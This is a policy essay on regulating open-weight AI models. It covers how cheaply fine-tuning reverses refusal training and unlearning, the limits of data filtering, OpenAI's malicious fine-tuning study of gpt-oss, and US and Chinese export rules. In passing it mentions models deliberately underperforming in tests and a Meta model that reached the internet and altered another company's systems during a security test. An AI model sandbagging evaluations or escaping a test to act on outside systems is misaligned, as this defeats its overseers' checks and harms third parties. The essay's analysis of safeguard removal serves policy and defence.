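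The objection to exempting small modifications is that some of the most dangerous changes are also the cheapest. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. Such changes fall far below the European threshold, so under the guidelines the people who make them have no provider duties. Gomes calls this a regulatory blind spot. The researchers also made the attack work on a closed model through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so the problem is not confined to open weights.

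Lowering the compute threshold would not solve this. Removing Osprey's safeguards with one training pass over ten examples of 1,000 tokens each takes about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, a billionth of the European allowance. A hospital that fine-tunes Osprey on 50,000 discharge letters of 500 tokens each uses about 7.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 2,500 times as much. Any threshold low enough to cover the safeguard removal would therefore also cover the hospital.

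Williams and colleagues expect that regulators will need to make original developers reduce the risks from later modification, for example by restricting what others can change. A developer that offers fine-tuning of a closed model can do this by inspecting the training examples and refusing jobs. With open weights, the developer has to consider likely modifications before it releases the model. Williams and colleagues also want governments to issue voluntary guidance and prepare targeted duties for modifiers who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

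Such duties would work better if they depended on what a modification does rather than how much compute it takes. For example, a law could forbid people to publish copies from which they have deliberately removed safeguards against weapons or hacking requests. The hospital would have no duties under this law, and a site such as Hugging Face would have a reason to take those copies down. But people who use a copy privately would be hard to detect. Modifiers can also increase the risk without meaning to, as Williams and colleagues note. A firm that fine-tunes a model to find flaws in its own software may also make the model better at attacking other people's software, and may not realise this unless someone tests the model.

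## Whether fine-tuning lowers ability or only hides it

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer worried about a dangerous skill can train the model to refuse requests that call for it, try to remove the skill by unlearning, or leave the relevant material out of pre-training so that the model never learns the skill. Any of these methods can bring a test score below a legal threshold, but they differ greatly in how much work someone else must do to raise it again.

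### Why refusal training and unlearning leave knowledge behind

In refusal training, the developer rewards the model for declining harmful requests. The model learns to recognise such requests and decline them. The training does not penalise it for retaining the requested information, so that information mostly stays in the weights.

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b on a benchmark that asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. Human experts score about 20% on it. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that a copy OpenAI trained to comply, and trained further in biology, scored higher than the experts. A threshold based on the released model's score would have treated the model as having no ability in this area.

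Unlearning is meant to lower a model's ability, not only hide it. One common method, RMU, changes the numbers that a model computes between reading a question and answering it. As Glarou and Jaggi (2026) explain in *DETER*, the developer trains the model so that these numbers become random for the unwanted subject and stay the same for other subjects. The model then does badly on questions about the unwanted subject even when it attempts them.

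Pre-training doesn't store each subject in its own place. Rathi and Radford (2026) argue in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that models are not organised in a way that lets anyone remove a single capability cleanly. Unlearning seems to leave the knowledge in the model but break the connection between a question and that knowledge. Further training then only has to repair the connection, which takes far less training than teaching the subject from scratch.

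Two experiments support this explanation. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026), researchers erased one logical clause from a trained network, trained the network on unrelated clauses, and found that the erased clause could come back. The weights moved almost entirely along the same line in the later training as in the erasure, so the later training was mostly undoing the erasure rather than shifting the weights at random.

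*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) tests this more directly by comparing an unlearned model with one that never saw the material. After harmless fine-tuning, the unlearned model tended to recover the forgotten content, although the fine-tuning data did not contain it. If unlearning had removed the knowledge, the fine-tuning should have affected both models in the same way.

Fine-tuning on harmless data does not always restore what a model has unlearned. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that irrelevant examples failed to do so, while a small number of relevant ones restored the knowledge fully. When a model had unlearned both biology and hacking, training it on material from one subject also brought back knowledge of the other. A developer that makes a model unlearn both therefore can't assume that an attacker must restore each separately.

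### How little it takes to reverse them

Bengio and colleagues cite several experiments for their claim that fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning. Refusals seem at least as easy to undo, since ten examples were enough in the experiment Gomes cites.

Casper and colleagues measure resistance to tampering in training steps, where each step updates the weights once after the model processes a batch of examples. Designers of a defence often report that it withstands training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers attack the same defences, the best hold for only several hundred steps, and many fail within dozens. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. A regulator should therefore give little weight to a developer's own figure for its model's resistance.

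None of the unlearning methods tested in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), new or old, withstood deliberate fine-tuning. A company that keeps its weights private can easily counter this by applying the unlearning again each time a customer fine-tunes the model. With open weights, whoever fine-tunes the model would have to reapply the unlearning themselves, which an attacker would not do.

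### Leaving the material out of pre-training

A model that never learned a subject has no hidden knowledge of it to uncover, so an attacker has to teach the subject to it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) tested how much harder this is. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one model on all the text and the others on text from which they had removed documents related to biological threats.

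A program searched every document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen", and flagged any document that contained at least two of them. In the strictest version, the researchers removed every flagged document, which was about 8% of the pre-training collection. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed flagged documents in the last stage of training and put the harmless ones back. The filtering used less than 1% as much compute as the training.

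The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On questions about weapons-related biology, they scored no better than chance when the test gave no answer choices. The researchers then fine-tuned the models for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as well as models with the best safeguards added after training.

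One of those safeguards was circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal computation when an unwanted subject comes up. Before any fine-tuning, models with circuit breaking scored lower on the multiple-choice test than filtered models. But circuit breaking quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopedia text, while the filtered models' scores did not change. A threshold based on scores at release would therefore have favoured the weaker safeguard.

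The result has several limits:

- The models were small and the researchers gave them no training in following instructions. Even the unfiltered one answered only about half the multiple-choice questions correctly, and guessing would get a quarter of them right.
- The questions tested knowledge that is harmless in itself, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They did not test whether a model could help someone through a laboratory project.
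- Filtering did not stop a model from using information it received with the question. Given the abstract of a relevant paper, filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied information together.
- Filtering seems to work for detailed knowledge and not for simple tendencies, such as writing abusive text.

The third limit matters a lot for open-weight models, because any user can connect one to a search engine. The model's own knowledge of the subject may still matter. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search more effectively than novices, and that nobody seems to have tested whether the same is true of large models on complex tasks.

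The figure of 10,000 steps also sounds more impressive than it is. By the usual formula, the attack took:

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3.05 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

This is about 0.06% of the compute used to train the model. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such run costs about $50. They treat 10,000 steps as enough to restore the lost performance, whereas O'Brien and colleagues say their models resisted that many.

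O'Brien and colleagues accept that the computation costs little, since an attacker who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run a few thousand more. They think good training data could be the real obstacle. The dataset they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. But they also say that nobody understands well how the effort put into such data affects the result.

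### Later tests of filtering

Later experiments confirm that filtering works better than unlearning, but they disagree about how long its effect lasts. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. When they removed individual medical words and passages from the training data, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the factor was about 30. They also found filtering ten times more resistant to adversarial fine-tuning than a leading unlearning method.

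Glarou and Jaggi also used medicine and counted how many tokens of medical text it took to make a treated model predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. They tried another method, suppression, in which the developer interrupts pre-training every 50 steps to make the model slightly worse at predicting medical documents. The table shows their results for the smallest and largest models.

| Treatment | Tokens to recover, 113 million parameters | Tokens to recover, 1.03 billion parameters |
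|---|---|---|
| Removing documents | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Removing individual words and passages | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Removing documents, then unlearning | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Removing documents, with suppression during pre-training | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

Suppression made the largest model about 20 times as resistant, with little loss of general ability. But two million tokens is very little training. One Nvidia H100 could process them in about 40 seconds at the chip speed that Maiwald and colleagues assume.

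In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, 100,000 tokens undid plain filtering, about 3,000 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted. The difference in model size probably explains only part of this gap. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical text, while O'Brien and colleagues tested its answers to questions. A model may pick up a field's vocabulary and style long before it can answer questions about it. The two measures would therefore give a regulator very different results on whether a model has "recovered", and question answering seems closer to what a law would be meant to address.

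Maiwald and colleagues ran a similar test on protein language models, which learn from the sequences of amino acids that make up proteins, much as ordinary language models learn from text. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins in the data. Leaving out viral proteins made the models worse at tasks involving them, especially the larger models, but left other abilities largely intact. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 GPU and cost $47 to $79.

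In that experiment, recovery took more compute in larger models. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, the number of tokens needed to undo plain filtering fell slightly as models grew, although each token takes more compute to process in a larger model. Today's leading open-weight models are hundreds of times larger than any of these models, so it is hard to say how well filtering would withstand fine-tuning in them.

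Careless data filtering may achieve very little. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) examined Evo 2, an open-weight model of genetic sequences whose developers had left out the genomes of many viruses. Fine-tuning quickly recovered the excluded knowledge in some cases. For some tasks, fine-tuning was unnecessary because a simple statistical analysis of the model's internal values gave useful predictions.

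OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. It had not halved the data for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. Wallace and colleagues compared the two models and found no clear drop in gpt-oss's biology scores. This is perhaps unsurprising, since a model can learn a good deal from the remaining half.

Filtering still looks like the best of these approaches for detailed scientific knowledge. An attacker has to find or create suitable material to restore what was filtered out, and harmless fine-tuning did not reverse the effect in O'Brien and colleagues' tests. But none of these experiments shows removal in the strict sense, where restoring the skill takes about as many resources as building a comparable model.

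### Training gpt-oss upward

A threshold can also fail when the developer hides nothing, because someone may teach a published model new skills. OpenAI studied this before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues used what they call malicious fine-tuning to try to make a nearly finished version as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking.

The researchers imagined an attacker who could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but had technical expertise, good reinforcement learning software, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars. They used OpenAI's own training methods, so in some respects they were probably better equipped than most real attackers.

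In biology, they trained the model to comply with requests, use a web browser and solve specialist problems. Its scores rose substantially on many tests, partly because it had stopped refusing and partly because it had become more capable. Comparing a single score before and after training could not have separated these two causes. The model still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

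OpenAI mainly compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the rest. On four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the two models did about equally well on average.

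OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable in biology, but often not by much:

- It was level with Kimi K2 on a test of practical knowledge that textbooks rarely contain.
- It was slightly better than DeepSeek at finding errors in procedures.
- It was too close to all three to separate on the long written answers about biological threats.
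- It was clearly better than the others on a new test of laboratory troubleshooting.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add only a little to the biological risk from existing open models. They gave malicious training to gpt-oss but not to the competing models, and they acknowledge that this underestimates what the competing models could do. This difference makes gpt-oss look worse by comparison, which strengthens their conclusion about added risk, but it also means that nobody had measured the total risk from open models.

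Hacking gave a different result. The researchers trained the model on 264 exercises that require breaking into a system or decoding something to find a hidden piece of text. Its score on professional-level exercises rose slightly, but the increase was small enough to be due to chance, and the score stayed below o3's. On simulated networks, where an attacker has to chain many steps together, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints.

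The original gpt-oss had never refused these exercises, so fine-tuning had no hidden ability to uncover. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach. OpenAI had already trained it extensively on long tasks, and a few hundred more exercises made little difference. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per task to solve three-quarters of the professional exercises. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but probably not on a live network without being noticed.

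### METR's criticisms

OpenAI asked METR and other outside reviewers to assess its method. METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent, and judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the urgent ones and part of the sixth. For example, OpenAI fixed a version of the error-finding test that had overstated models' performance, and added training material that more closely resembled the test.

The sixth recommendation was to publish clear criteria for the "High" level. OpenAI answered that it makes a holistic judgement, and later that it sets internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share the thresholds or the reasons for them. This is a serious gap, because the main finding is that gpt-oss stayed below o3, which was itself below "High". o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, so its rating below "High" depended a good deal on the fourth,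 and outsiders can't tell how much.

METR also describes how narrow its task was. OpenAI wanted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days and did not ask whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review and approve its account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a comparison between the published study and an earlier draft.

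A further limitation, given in a footnote, is that OpenAI did not ask METR to consider anyone with more resources than the imagined attacker. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model and publishes the new weights. The start-up might mean no harm, but its work would save a later attacker most of the expense.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses in their work. Their training sets were small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. They used simple tools and did not try adding back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They also warn against looking only at added risk, because a series of releases, each slightly more capable than the last, can reach a dangerous level even though every one passes.

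The study describes one model in 2025 and shouldn't reassure anyone about later ones. In 2026, Casper and colleagues wrote that they knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. Open models have since become much better at hacking, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox show. Most of the newer experiments described here test safeguards on small research models and don't measure the worst a leading model could do.

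In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should set more conservative triggers for open models. The framework is a joint document from the social enterprise Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai.

### A threshold on recoverable capability

Tencent released Hy4 with reduced cyber functions, but a low hacking score would not show whether the skill was gone or only hidden. A model can also deliberately underperform in a test. The obvious remedy is to test what a model can do after further training. Under a threshold on recoverable capability, testers train the model as an attacker might, within a fixed budget, and the legal limit applies to the best score they reach.

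The law covers a model if *s*(*b*), the best score anyone can reach with budget *b*, is at least the threshold *T*. Testers cannot measure *s*(*b*) exactly, because they can only try some of the possible approaches. Apart from chance variation in the test, their best result, *r*(*b*), can't be higher than *s*(*b*), and it may be much lower. Testers who reach *T* have therefore shown that the model is covered, but if they fall short, an attacker with better ideas might still reach it.

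The rule therefore needs a safety margin *m*, and should exempt a model only if:

*r*(*b*) + *m* < *T*

Nobody has a good way to calculate *m* yet. Casper and colleagues note that results depend on the training data, the settings and the type of modification, and that no standard set of tests covers all of them. A regulator could start with a large margin and reduce it if independent teams, working on the same model with the same budget, kept reaching similar scores.

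The budget has to cover more than computing. O'Brien and colleagues' attack cost perhaps $50 to run but used data that had been expensive to make. A law that allowed testers "$1,000 of compute" would give one verdict if they already had the data and possibly another if they had to write it themselves. The rule should state:

- the amount of compute, or the money available to rent it
- which existing data the testers may use, and how much they can spend on new material
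- the number of specialists, their experience and how long they have.

The final test should normally allow a search engine, because filtered models can still use information they look up. Without one, the test would measure what a model remembers rather than what it can do, which is what matters to an attacker.

### An example in which the budget decides

Suppose a law requires a licence to publish any model that can solve at least 50% of a set of hacking exercises, with a safety margin of five points. A developer filters hacking material out of the training data for a hypothetical model, Plover, which solves 20% of the exercises when released. Three teams then work on identical copies.

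| Budget | Computing | New data | Staff | Total | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $1,000 | None | One engineer for a week, $5,000 | $6,000 | 24% |
| Medium | $100,000 | $50,000 | Three specialists for two months, $100,000 | $250,000 | 41% |
| Large | $3 million | $500,000 | Ten specialists for six months, $1 million | $4.5 million | 58% |

The developer can publish Plover without a licence if the law specifies the small or medium budget, but not if it specifies the large one. The weights are the same in each case, and none of the teams made a mistake. The legislature has to decide which attackers it wants to guard against, because the test can't determine that.

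The budget should match that of the best-funded group that is reasonably likely to publish its work or lose control of it, which argues for something nearer the large budget. A typical criminal's budget would be close to the small one, but Tse and colleagues point out that whoever modifies a model can pass it on to many others. A small-time criminal can therefore download a copy that somebody else spent $4.5 million improving. METR's hypothetical start-up would create this problem.

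The budget also has an upper limit, because there is little point in spending more to test Plover than an attacker would need to build a model with the same ability from scratch. Setting the limit at the cost of improving another open model would let each release justify the next, as in the series that Wallace and colleagues warn about. A fixed budget and a fixed threshold avoid this, though they may block a model that adds almost nothing to what people can already download.

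Spending millions of dollars on testing every open-weight release would be excessive and would leave open models to the largest companies. A regulator could begin with the small budget and stop there if the model is already over the threshold, or if it remains far below and further training barely changes its score. Only models between these cases would need the larger tests, so most university models would never need them. The testers also have to guard or delete the copies they have trained, since a successful test creates a model that the law is meant to prevent. OpenAI did not release the weights of its maliciously fine-tuned models.

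### How budgets age

Published weights stay the same, but the cost of improving them falls. Suppose the cheapest way to get Plover to 50% costs $1 million today, and that this cost halves every year. The number of years before a budget *b* is enough is then:

log₂(cost today / *b*)

For the medium budget of $250,000, this is log₂(4), or two years. A test could correctly find that Plover is safe against that budget, but the finding would be false two years later.

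To protect against this, testers need a larger budget than the attackers they are guarding against. If the law is meant to guard against a $250,000 attack for five years, and costs halve every year, testers need 2⁵ times as much, or $8 million, which is more than the large budget in the example. Testers could instead measure the model's ability at several smaller budgets and extend the curve, as Wallace and colleagues did to estimate the effect of hundreds of attempts. But such curves can change shape, especially when a new training method appears.

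A testing budget is better set in dollars than in FLOP because a fixed sum buys more computing as prices fall, so each new model gets a stronger test. A budget in FLOP would keep the amount of training constant while attackers could afford more. Neither budget adjusts for better training methods, so the regulator would have to let testers use the best ones available and review the figure regularly.

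Data can become easy to get much more suddenly than computing power can. If a filtered model is protected mainly by a lack of good training data, one person can remove that protection from every copy at once by publishing a suitable dataset. Skill can spread in a similar way when experts release software that others can run without understanding it. For an open-weight model, it would therefore be safer to assume that any data one capable group could assemble will eventually be available to everyone, and to give testers that data from the start.

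## What a threshold can do once weights are public

A test before release is useful only if someone can act on the result, but export law usually gives officials no power to do so when a developer plans to publish the weights.

### Why export law leaves published information alone

Export controls keep technology from foreign buyers who could not otherwise get it. Once the technology is on a public website, those buyers can get it without the exporter, so requiring a licence would burden the exporter without keeping the technology from them. American export rules therefore do not apply to published software and technology. The National Law Review says this is why class 4E091, from the unenforced January 2025 rule, leaves out open weights.

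For weights, the exclusion also covers the act of publishing. A company would need a licence to send a closed model trained on 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to one bank in Brazil, and the Bureau of Industry and Security would review the application with a presumption of denial. The company would not need a licence to publish the same weights online, where anyone, including the bank, could download them.

This seems inconsistent with the bureau's reasons for refusing. It called the risk from even one diversion of weights "extreme", because a terrorist group could gain permanent use of the model and it would be hard to stop others from copying it. The same is true of weights that a developer publishes. The bureau exempted those because, in January 2025, it knew of no open-weight model above 10²⁶ FLOP, the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones, and it judged that the benefits outweighed the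 risks "for now". It also cited a July 2024 report from another Commerce Department agency, the NTIA, which favoured monitoring open weights over restricting them. Open models are still behind closed ones, but only by a few months.

Export law could regulate weights by their function instead of treating them as information. The same American regulations control encryption software for its "functional capacity", not its informational value, and license it much like a physical product. Weights seem to fit that description better than a journal article does, since people run them rather than read them. A government could probably require a licence to publish weights without restricting published research, though American developers might challenge the requirement on free-speech grounds.

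### How one release affects other models

Under 4E091, publishing one model can also free others from control. A private copy of a published model is exempt if its additional training stays within 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25%, whichever is higher. Law-firm summaries conflict on this limit, but the text of the entry confirms Perkins Coie's version. (The bureau's introduction to the rule gives 2 × 10²⁵, apparently by mistake.) Alder, Birch and Cedar each added 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to a published version of Osprey, so none of them would need a licence even for a private copy.

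The entry has a rule for distillation too. If more than a tenth of a model's training uses unpublished data from a single other model (the teacher), the developer must count the operations that produced the data and, unless the teacher's weights are public, those used to train the teacher. A student trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the answers of a private teacher that took 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP has a total of at least 1.2 × 10²⁶, which is above the threshold. If the teacher's developer publishes its weights, the student's count falls to 3 × 10²⁵ plus the operations used to generate the answers, and the student will probably need no licence.

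The bureau also wanted to exempt closed models weaker than the best published one, reasoning that nobody would bother to steal them. The entry exempts a closed model if it was trained with fewer operations than someone would need to match the best published model on common benchmarks using the most efficient published methods. If matching that model would take 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the licence threshold in effect rises from 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

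The clause works badly when the best open model is efficient, and Chinese developers publish such models. If published methods can match that model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the clause exempts only closed models below that figure, which never needed a licence. A closed model that took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and performs worse than the open one would still need a licence, contrary to the bureau's stated intent.

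### China's automatic licences

China's draft also exempts technology that is already public. A covered model is not public until its first release, so that release would need an automatic licence. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson said these licences will let exports proceed "upon registration", according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. The ministry also proposes automatic licences for computing centres that Chinese companies run abroad, joint research that uses overseas resources, and work on international standards.

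| Situation | US class 4E091 (not enforced) | China's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Weights already public | No licence | No licence |
| First publication of a covered model | No licence | Automatic licence |
| Closed model weaker than the best public one | No licence if its training compute is low enough | No general exemption |
| Private copy made from public weights | No licence within the allowance for added training | No stated rule |

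Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian think tank ASPI, points out in his newsletter *AI Under Heaven* that the ministry has no established procedure for automatic licences for technology. China has used such licences for imported goods since 2004, and companies usually wait ten working days. The spokesperson's wording suggests something closer to immediate export, whereas ten working days would be enough to run a set of benchmarks on a new model, but not to train it for months, as an attacker might.

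Colville thinks the ministry mainly wants to monitor releases, since open-source AI is central to the leadership's strategy, but could later use the licences to delay or block releases. Thorbecke similarly argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is not stopping the outflow but is making clear that it can. If officials can refuse a licence, the scheme provides a check before release that the American rule lacks; otherwise, it is only a notification duty.

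The exclusion for public technology also gives companies an incentive to publish large models before the rule is final, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes. Four days after the announcement, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, software that makes models cheaper to run. Colville thinks DeepInfer might have needed a licence under the draft, because it supports a DeepSeek model that topped one list of the most-used models. Now that DeepInfer is public, it probably doesn't need one.

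### The American exemption of August 2026

On 4 August 2026, White House officials told leading AI companies how they would run the voluntary review under Executive Order 14409, and said it would exclude open-weight models. The government has not published the framework, so all accounts of it rely on unnamed sources, and they differ on whose models are exempt.

- The Wall Street Journal's Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, wrote that the exemption covers open models made by US companies. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported the same.
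- A Bloomberg story, The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, was about Chinese models.
- Politico's reporters, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, wrote that the policy would not apply to open models and gave no nationality.
- MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, took it to cover both American and Chinese models.

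MacCarthy's reading is probably correct. Ramkumar also reports that the White House would ask only the makers of closed US models with state-of-the-art hacking ability to submit them, which excludes all open or Chinese models. But the exemption may not be permanent. Xinhua, China's state news agency, cites the Journal as saying that other open-weight models could face review later if their abilities jump.

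Later measures do not seem to have changed the exemption. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the voluntary accord of 29 September, in which six companies promised internal controls and outside audits. The signers include Nvidia and Meta, whose open-weight models may therefore get some outside scrutiny. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place a month later. Chinese developers and small American ones did not sign.

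### Arguments over restricting open weights

MacCarthy attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, a new industry group. Some officials had suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for the distillation of American ones, a trade grievance that has little to do with how dangerous a model is.

The economic case for not restricting open weights is that any company with servers can offer them, so hosts compete and prices fall toward the cost of computing, as Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains. Small firms can also use open weights to build products that large developers would not, and the Bureau of Industry and Security gave the example of leading translation apps.

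Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also argues that openness improves security. Outsiders can look for weaknesses in an open model, and a bank can use one to search its own systems for flaws without sending its code to another company. The bank also can't lose access to the model overnight, as Anthropic's customers did with Mythos and Fable in June. Nvidia and Anthropic have opposing commercial interests in this debate, because Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

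MacCarthy agrees that banning open models in general would be a terrible idea, but he argues that publishing a model's weights does not reduce the risks that justify a review. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. If that version is capable enough to require a review, Meta would avoid the review by releasing weights it cannot recall. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory reviews of both open and closed models.

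A review of an open model can ignore its safeguards and measure recoverable capability. This answers the common objection that the review is pointless because users can strip the safeguards out. MacCarthy gives a weaker answer, that people can also strip out a closed model's safeguards through fine-tuning or distillation. They can, but the closed model's developer can try to stop them.

Some supporters of open weights accept reviews. The Manhattan Institute wants American laboratories to publish weights on a regular schedule in return for protection from antitrust law, but only after each model passes an independent risk evaluation. If a model fails, MacCarthy wants the government to ban it. The administration's national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours.

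Restricting models may also miss the real vulnerability, which is often in the systems under attack. GLM-5.3 could attack Firefox because the fixes were public before they had reached users. Faster updates would block such attacks from any model, including models already downloaded. This argument is strong for browsers but weaker for hospital equipment that nobody updates, and no software patch protects people from a new pathogen. The argument is also compatible with a threshold, because defenders can use test results to judge when to hurry.

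### What a ban could reach

MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who says that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so a US ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. The largest models take longer than that. At 4 bits per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes and would download in about three hours at a gigabit per second. That is still much faster than a government can issue a ban, and the files fit on an ordinary external hard drive.

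Running the model is harder. Just holding Kimi K3's weights in memory takes at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each, so most people would have to rent them. MacCarthy points out that US law can reach both hosting sites such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A ban therefore has some force against very large models, but much less against gpt-oss-120b, which takes up about 60 gigabytes at the same precision and fits on one such chip.

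A hosting site can delete a model's page and block exact copies by their digital fingerprint, a short code computed from a file's contents. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so the site would need another way to recognise fine-tuned or compressed copies. A cloud company can stop offering the model as a ready-made service, but customers can still rent bare machines and load their own files, which the company does not normally inspect. The January 2025 export rule directed cloud companies to question certain foreign-owned customers who wanted to train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. A training run of that size is easy to notice because it occupies thousands of chips for months, but a downloaded model running on 18 chips is hard to distinguish from other jobs.

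Copies on private computers and foreign servers would escape a US ban. MacCarthy accepts that offshore hosts are the main difficulty and hopes for cooperation with China. He compares a ban to laws against guns and child sexual abuse images, which governments enforce even though some criminals evade them. The comparison with guns is weak, because seizing a gun removes it from circulation, while anyone can easily replace a deleted file. Illegal images are a closer match. Laws against them deter many people and let the police prosecute others, but the images still circulate.

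How much a ban would help therefore depends on the harm. Keeping a model from 99% of would-be criminals would greatly reduce fraud, which many people commit on a small scale. It might barely affect the risk of one catastrophic attack, because well-funded groups are among the most likely to have kept a copy. Banks and hospitals that obey the ban would lose a tool for defending themselves. MacCarthy gives no figures on how well takedowns work for models. Any estimate would require knowing where people run the models. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) urges policymakers to base decisions about Chinese open models on a detailed understanding of how people deploy them.

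### Control before release

Before publication, one company holds the weights, and officials know where to find that company. Even an imperfect check before release may therefore achieve more than an expensive search for copies afterward. With the August exemption, the federal government gave up its main opportunity for such a check on open models, though the check was only voluntary.

American officials have no direct way to check a model that a Chinese company publishes from China. MacCarthy suggests requiring all models, open or closed, foreign or domestic, to comply with US safety rules before they can enter the American market. This would give developers who want American businesses to use their models a reason to submit them before release. Developers who don't care about American customers could still ignore the requirement, and only their own governments could stop them from publishing.

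After a model's weights are published, a threshold can still impose duties on companies that host the model, sell access to it or publish a stronger version, because those companies are easy to find. It has very little effect on someone who keeps the files on a private computer.

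## How class-based controls on chemicals work

Lawmakers faced the problem of altered copies in drug law decades before anyone published a language model's weights. When a law bans drugs by name, a chemist can slightly change a banned molecule to get a substance the law doesn't mention. The new drug may work as well as the old one, or be much stronger.

Larkin (2024), in *Twenty-First Century Illicit Drugs and Their Discontents*, counts more than 1,100 of these "designer drugs". He writes that laboratories can take six to eight months to identify a new one, and by then its makers may have moved on to the next.

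A class-based control covers every member of a defined family, including those nobody has made yet. A hypothetical drug called dravine shows how the possible rules differ. The law bans dravine, so a chemist replaces one of its atoms and sells the result as dravine-2.

### Listing substances one at a time

The US Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five lists, called schedules. Schedule I, the strictest, is for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use, such as heroin. Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid 50 to 100 times as potent as morphine, is in Schedule II because doctors use it to treat severe pain.

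Before the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can permanently add a substance to the controlled substance schedules, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has to evaluate it on eight factors, including its effects on the body, its history of abuse and the risk to public health. If HHS recommends against control, the DEA can't add it. In an emergency, the DEA can put a substance in Schedule I for two years after considering only three of the factors.

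These evaluations are slow. The DEA asked HHS to evaluate seven variants of fentanyl in April 2023 and received the results in October 2024, almost 19 months later, according to its Federal Register notice. DEA officials told GAO that even an emergency listing typically took more than a year (*Synthetic Opioids*, 2021). According to a DEA fact sheet, the agency listed 17 variants one by one between 2015 and early 2018. During those reviews, it collected information on at least 492 fatal overdoses.

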